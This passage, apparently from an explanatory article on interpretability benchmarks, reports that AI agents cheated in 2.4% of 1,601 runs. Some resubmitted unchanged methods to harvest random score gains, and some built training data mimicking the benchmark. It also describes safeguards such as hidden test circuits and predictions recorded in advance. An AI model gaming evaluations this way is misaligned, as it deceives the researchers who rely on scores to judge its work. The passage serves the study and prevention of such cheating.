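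Anyone rebuilding the tools for a new architecture would also need to protect the tests from cheating, which Chen and colleagues detected in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score through random variation, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark. The researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and made them describe each method before seeing any results. Both precautions could be used in a rebuild by making agents record their predictions before each intervention and keeping some of the test circuits private. If all the circuits are published, the next generation of models may learn the answers, as Claude Opus 4.1 had learned the Mary and John circuit.
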